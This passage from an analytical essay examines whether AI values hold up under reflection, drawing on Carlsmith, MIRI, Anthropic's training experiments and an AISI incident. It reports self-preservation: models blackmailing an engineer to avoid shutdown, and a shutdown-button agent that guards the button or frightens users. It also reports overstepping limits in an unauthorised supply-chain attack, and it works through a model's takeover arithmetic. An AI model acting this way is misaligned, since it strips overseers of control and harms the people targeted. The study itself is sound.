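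Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, even in a GPT-4o run that went through 101 versions. Stroganov searched all 134 prompts from the 18 runs without an assigned aim for words connected with domination, deception and power-seeking, and found none. On average, about two-thirds of the prompts in each of those runs mentioned curiosity or exploration. So these models tended to include curiosity when they could have left it out, though none of them had a way to replace it with calculation.

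The models changed more when they were trying to be happier. In 8 of those 18 runs, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user. GPT-4o first wrote that, as an AI, it does not feel emotions as humans do, and ended up writing about "the boundless dance of existence". Grok-4 kept its name in two runs, but in the third it renamed itself Lumen at the first revision. All three runs had the same starting point and instructions, so the difference is a small and harmless case of the kind of accident Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

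The experiment did not change the models' weights, and it measured the content of the prompts, which may differ from what the models would do. Stroganov also had a judge compare GPT-4o's answers before and after 20 of its revisions, and the judge could not reliably prefer either answer for any of them. GPT-4o's values may have lasted through 101 versions partly because the rewriting had little effect. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

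Some evidence suggests that reasoning affects the values a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning moved models' answers towards self-enhancement (which includes power) and conservation (which includes security), two groups of values in a standard psychological scheme. But the models were not reasoning about their own goals. Neither of the 2026 studies ran the experiment Herd had asked for, which was to have a model question its top goal at length and then check whether it behaved differently.

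### When strange values become dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if reflection left a superintelligent AI with values nobody intended, it would be able to take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless. Even an AI with nearly human values could produce a terrible outcome. One that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

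Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, largely accepts this for an AI that people would trust to run the world, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign". But Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic soon after writing the essay, thinks developers should aim for the easier goal of AIs that follow instructions without seizing power or resisting correction, which an AI might do despite very strange motives. In a talk in December 2025, he compared such an AI to an image classifier. A classifier may label an altered picture of a gorilla a school bus, a mistake no person would make, and still recognise new photographs of cats well.

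He also imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty". The two concepts require the same behaviour throughout training but differ in some other cases. If the honest AI refuses to lie its way to power, the schmonest one may refuse too. The difference is catastrophic only if it shows up in a situation where the AI could do great harm and leads the AI to do that harm.

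For Carlsmith, an AI's decision to go rogue depends on how much it wants power, how averse it is to the acts involved, how much it fears failure, and how satisfied it is with the alternatives. Some invented numbers show how these combine. Say that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at −50, and carrying on with its work at 0. If it has a 0.2 chance of success, it expects

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20

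so it carries on working. If the chance is 0.9, the total is 85, and only an aversion to the acts themselves worth more than that will hold it back. Carlsmith criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming that takeover would be so easy that any desire for it would be enough. That could be true of a superintelligence, but he is mainly interested in the AIs that come before it, because people could use their help to make later ones safe.

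By this standard, some changes in values matter much more than others. An AI that lost its curiosity might be less interesting to talk to but no more dangerous. SuperClaude's decision to force people to be safe is far worse, because it gives the AI a reason to seek power over them.

Carlsmith also gives some weight to how AIs have behaved so far. When he gave his talk, he had not seen an AI reason that its favourite world would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore take over. Models had schemed, but for more familiar reasons, such as completing a task or surviving.

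### Whether an AI would stay corrigible

MIRI replies that corrigibility is itself hard to preserve as an AI's abilities grow. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that reprints parts of the supplement, gives two main reasons. Training for corrigibility is likely to produce brittle proxies for it, and solving hard problems largely means finding ways around obstacles, which from the AI's point of view include its developers' restrictions.

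MIRI tried unsuccessfully to design an agent that would accept being shut down with a button. Let U₁ measure how well an AI follows instructions and U₂ how cleanly it shuts down. Pressing the button is supposed to switch the AI from maximising U₁ to maximising U₂. While the AI is maximising U₁, it has a reason to keep people away from the button and, if it can edit its own code, to delete the part that makes the switch. A designer could instead have it maximise a combined function from the start, equal to U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. But if the AI expects 10 from U₁ and 4 from U₂, it will still guard the button. Rescaling U₂ so that both come to 10 would make the AI indifferent to the button, but only until its expectations change. If its work goes badly and it expects only 6 from carrying on, it will do better if someone presses the button, so it has a reason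 to frighten the user into pressing it.

The researchers wanted corrigibility to be reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to edit itself would keep it and build it into any AI it made. Max Harms, another researcher at MIRI, goes further in a podcast interview. He expects any larger preference about the world, even a good one, to become distorted as an AI repeatedly improves itself. In his view, the only safe design is an AI that has no such preferences and defers entirely to its operators.

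Carlsmith concedes that an AI with a long-term aim and an aversion to lying may find a route to power that involves no lies. He also advises against making the prohibition absolute, since the AI might then become obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of a lie. The aversion therefore has to be finite, so something can outweigh it. In the takeover example, an aversion of 100 is enough to deter the AI when it expects to gain 85. If greater ability doubles the value of success to 200, the expected gain rises to 175 and the same aversion no longer deters it.

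Carlsmith thinks the failed designs for corrigible AI show less than MIRI supposes, because they concern agents that maximise a consistent utility function over time. A corrigible AI might be more like a person who won't lie, even when one lie today would save them from telling five later. It could rule out resisting shutdown in the same way, then choose among the remaining actions. Carlsmith says people have argued, if rather sketchily, that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless world under extreme optimisation, but he knows of no similar argument that slightly wrong rules of conduct lead to a bid for power.

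That is a fair criticism of the existing arguments, but it doesn't show that such rules would survive reflection. A rule against certain actions works only as long as the AI agrees with us about which actions it covers, and the AI could come to reinterpret the rule. An audience member at the talk pointed out that an AI that searches hard for the best option will consider very weird ones, where similar values are most likely to diverge. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry, but he hoped it would matter less for an AI that uses honesty to rule out actions than for one that looks for the most honest action possible.

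Carlsmith suggests that developers make an AI more capable only in settings where it has no chance of seizing power, test it thoroughly at that level, and then give it more freedom. This would help catch values that shift during an upgrade. It would help less with an AI like SuperClaude, which could pass every test and reinterpret its goals months later, in the middle of a job. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs refusing power if they have strange drives, and he wants people to use earlier AIs to find an alternative.

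## Whether understanding values makes them hold

An AI that knew why it had its values might be harder to talk out of them, and less likely to reinterpret them as SuperClaude did. Anthropic has built much of its training on this hope, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in *Claude's Constitution*. The document describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, and the company also uses it to train them. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, also argues that an AI with strange motives could still be safe.

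Anthropic prefers explaining a rule to imposing it, partly because it thinks a model draws conclusions about itself from what its training rewards. Suppose Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person. It might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to, and that belief could affect its behaviour in many other settings.

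They also expect that understanding the reasons for a value helps it hold under pressure. Someone who holds a value only because others imposed it may rationalise it away, while a value that its holder has understood, examined and endorsed keeps the holder steady. They hope Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the values in the document. They invite Claude to challenge any of these values, and want to know if it ends up disagreeing.

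Suppose an AI has been told never to delete its activity logs. If it knows only the rule, it may decide that it can move the logs to a disk nobody can read. If it also knows that the logs let people notice its mistakes, it can see that moving them would do the same damage as deleting them, and it can answer someone who says the rule is pointless. But the explanation helps only if the AI cares whether people notice its mistakes, and most of the dispute is about whether it would care.

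Askell and Carlsmith also prepare Claude for discovering that its real character doesn't match their description. People find faults in themselves without giving up their deeper values, and they ask Claude to do the same. They suggest that Claude's commitment to safety may be partly a choice, rather than something that was already true of it. This is a sensible answer to Herd's worry about what an AI might find when it examines its goals, but an AI would need some existing attachment to safety to make that choice.

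Anthropic relies partly on Claude agreeing with the values it is taught, but it also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident that its reasoning supports doing so. Askell and colleagues admit that this is uncomfortable. They write that if Claude doesn't accept the reasons for it, they may create the split between values and action that they want to avoid.

### Training on reasons

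The best evidence for the approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In one transcript, the model wrote that its plan was an "ethical gray area" that "could be considered blackmail". It went ahead because its main goal was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do if the company decommissioned it.

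The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. For another version of these examples, they had a model write the responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, but the responses still contained more reasoning about ethics.

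| Extra training | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk it through, whereas in the tests the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act. Such a small set of conversations worked so well despite this large difference, which is good evidence that the model learned something more general than how to pass the tests.

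It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. Claude drafted the advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The drafts presumably gave reasons too, so giving reasons was not enough. The reasons may have had to be good ones, or the rewriting may have improved the advice in some other way.

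A second experiment tested rationalisation more directly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained Qwen models on documents about a set of rules before showing them examples of good behaviour. When the documents stated five rules and little else, one model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm in 20% of cases, and another did so in 6%. When the documents also explained the values behind the rules, the figures fell to 2% and zero. Documents of the same length that added more detailed rules instead reduced them only to 12% and 2%.

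That is a small version of the failure Herd fears, and explanations reduced it. But both experiments tested models on fairly short tasks with their weights fixed. Neither let a model revise its values or gave it months of work in which to reconsider them. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This shows that the improvement can survive some further training, but it doesn't show that it would survive the model's own scrutiny. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

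### Knowing and caring

MIRI's replies to the idea that understanding protects values predate both the constitution and these experiments. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave the best-known reply in 2013, when he described a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. He argued that by the time an AI is clever enough to understand exactly what its programmers meant, it is already acting on the goal they gave it when they understood less. It could work out what they had intended and still have no reason to adopt that goal.

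In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI somewhat more optimistic. He accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, but he distinguished this from having a statement of those values that people can consult and could in principle build into a machine. An AI that only understands values might lie about them or keep quiet. But people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad, and it answered about as well as an ordinary person would.

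Barnett argued that MIRI had once described two obstacles. People might fail to specify what they want, or the AI might not care about what they specified. He quoted a 2017 talk in which Soares presented Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett thought GPT-4 had made the first obstacle much smaller, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

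Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting anything into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder. Another commenter pointed out that a programmer could also give a machine access to human judgement by having it dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, but that nobody would think this solved the problem.

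The phone comparison seems unfair to language models. As one commenter replied, a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision, while a model's understanding of ethics is in the same network that makes the decision. Another commenter said that MIRI used to picture an AI built for abstract reasoning that would work out human values later, when it was too late to use them in its design, whereas developers now start with a model that already has the concepts and try to make it act on them. Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness this way, because they had no concept of it. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

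Barnett is right that this removes a difficulty, because developers no longer have to define honesty in code. But a model that understands honesty won't necessarily want to be honest. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this difference between understanding values and holding them. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions about values and to blackmail less, so they had not simply memorised it. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did so, which suggests that a model can know Claude's values without fully adopting them.

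Soares had already discounted correct moral answers as evidence. He noted that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that a chimpanzee made much more intelligent would be no more likely than an equally enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. The Anthropic tests go beyond such answers, because they measure what a model does when it has a chance to do harm. They are still weak evidence against his theory, which allows for this good behaviour until an AI becomes far more capable.

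### Why children learn not to steal

Children start out knowing much less about ethics than a language model, and most of them come to care about it anyway. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put this to Yudkowsky in a conversation they later published. A child whose parents punish stealing could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Most children learn at least some of the first lesson, and Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't.

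Yudkowsky answered with the analogy of an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold has this effect only because the animal already has instructions for making fur and a way to sense the cold. In his view, punishment and example similarly bring out a morality that children can assemble from inborn parts, which an AI given the same lessons would lack.

He estimated how much inborn information a brain needs. The human genome has 3 billion letters of two bits each, which comes to 750 megabytes. If a tenth of that does anything, and a tenth of the remainder wires the brain, the wiring instructions take up

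750 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 megabytes

Evolution found these instructions by an extremely slow search among creatures that traded favours and tried to deceive one another. Yudkowsky doesn't expect gradient descent on a huge network to arrive at anything similar.

Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old is bad at judging when he will get caught, so "never steal" works better for him than "steal when it's safe", and the habit then sticks. Yudkowsky allowed that something like this could happen with an arbitrary rule, such as never pressing a red button, but thought the evidence for inborn instincts about cheating was too strong for it to explain why people don't steal. For Alexander's mechanism to work in an AI, developers would have to catch nearly every early lapse.

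An experiment by Li and colleagues is relevant to the fur coat example. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on identical examples of preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a love of American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. So Yudkowsky was right that the same lesson can produce different values in different learners. But the researchers created the difference between these learners with ordinary text. An AI may not need a human's inborn instincts if earlier training on text can partly replace them, although preferring cheap paintings is much easier to learn than staying honest when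 lying would be advantageous.

### Judging values by those same values

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against expecting an intelligent AI to correct values that its training got wrong. Its example is an AI that wants giant cheesecakes. This AI would correct its false beliefs, but it would judge its love of cheesecake by that same love. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that, if asked why such a clever machine remains trapped by such a silly goal, it would ask why people are trapped by loving their families.

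This is a strong argument against relying on intelligence to repair bad values. It does not show that good values will disappear, since an AI that really valued honesty would also judge honesty by its own standards, and would keep it. The reply therefore leaves Anthropic's claim about endorsed values largely intact. It does challenge the idea that an explanation can create a value in an AI that has no existing value for the explanation to appeal to. For example, telling the cheesecake AI that activity logs protect people would teach it more about the logs without making it care about protecting people.

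But training on an explanation is different from hearing one. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical advice, they changed its weights, so they could change its inclinations as well as its beliefs. The cheesecake argument would apply only after this training, when the model examined the values it then had.

The same argument makes it hard to learn much from a model's approval of its own values. *Section 7*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Anthropic showed four models the whole constitution and asked each about it 25 times. Mythos Preview endorsed the document in its opening sentence every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 48% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 16%. Mythos Preview also pointed out in all 25 responses that asking a model to judge the document that had shaped it was circular, and Claude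 Opus 4.6 did so in 13.

Some made-up numbers show how little a "yes" can prove. Suppose it is equally likely that a model holds its values and that it has only learned to profess them. A model that holds them always endorses them, and one that merely professes them does so 95% of the time. After hearing "yes", the probability that the model really holds them is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

so the answer has barely changed anything. A "no" would be much more informative, which is one reason for Anthropic to ask.

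People similarly examine their upbringing with values they got from it, and nobody concludes from this that all human convictions are fake. But people can usually point to times when they had to give something up to keep to a conviction, which is better evidence that they hold it than saying they agree with it. AI should be judged by the same kind of evidence.

### When a model knows better

One such occasion came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off, and some took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

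In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Anthropic's Claude model Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Such an attack reaches its target through software the target relies on.

A model can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. The one in Anthropic's blackmail transcript recognised that its plan could count as blackmail and went ahead anyway. This is close to what Bensinger described, except that the model may have cared to some extent but cared more about its assigned goal. Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero for misconduct on the company's own tests. The methods were therefore probably not enough to prevent the attack by Mythos 5. But neither case shows that reflection changed an AI's values, since a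 model can also act badly on the values it already had.

Carlsmith has argued that anyone who counts AI's failures as evidence about its values must count its successes too. That seems fair, and the fall from 22% to about 1% in Anthropic's tests is a success that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory gave no particular reason to expect. But it can be hard to tell what counts as a success. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, after training on scenarios similar to their blackmail tests, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in those tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training.
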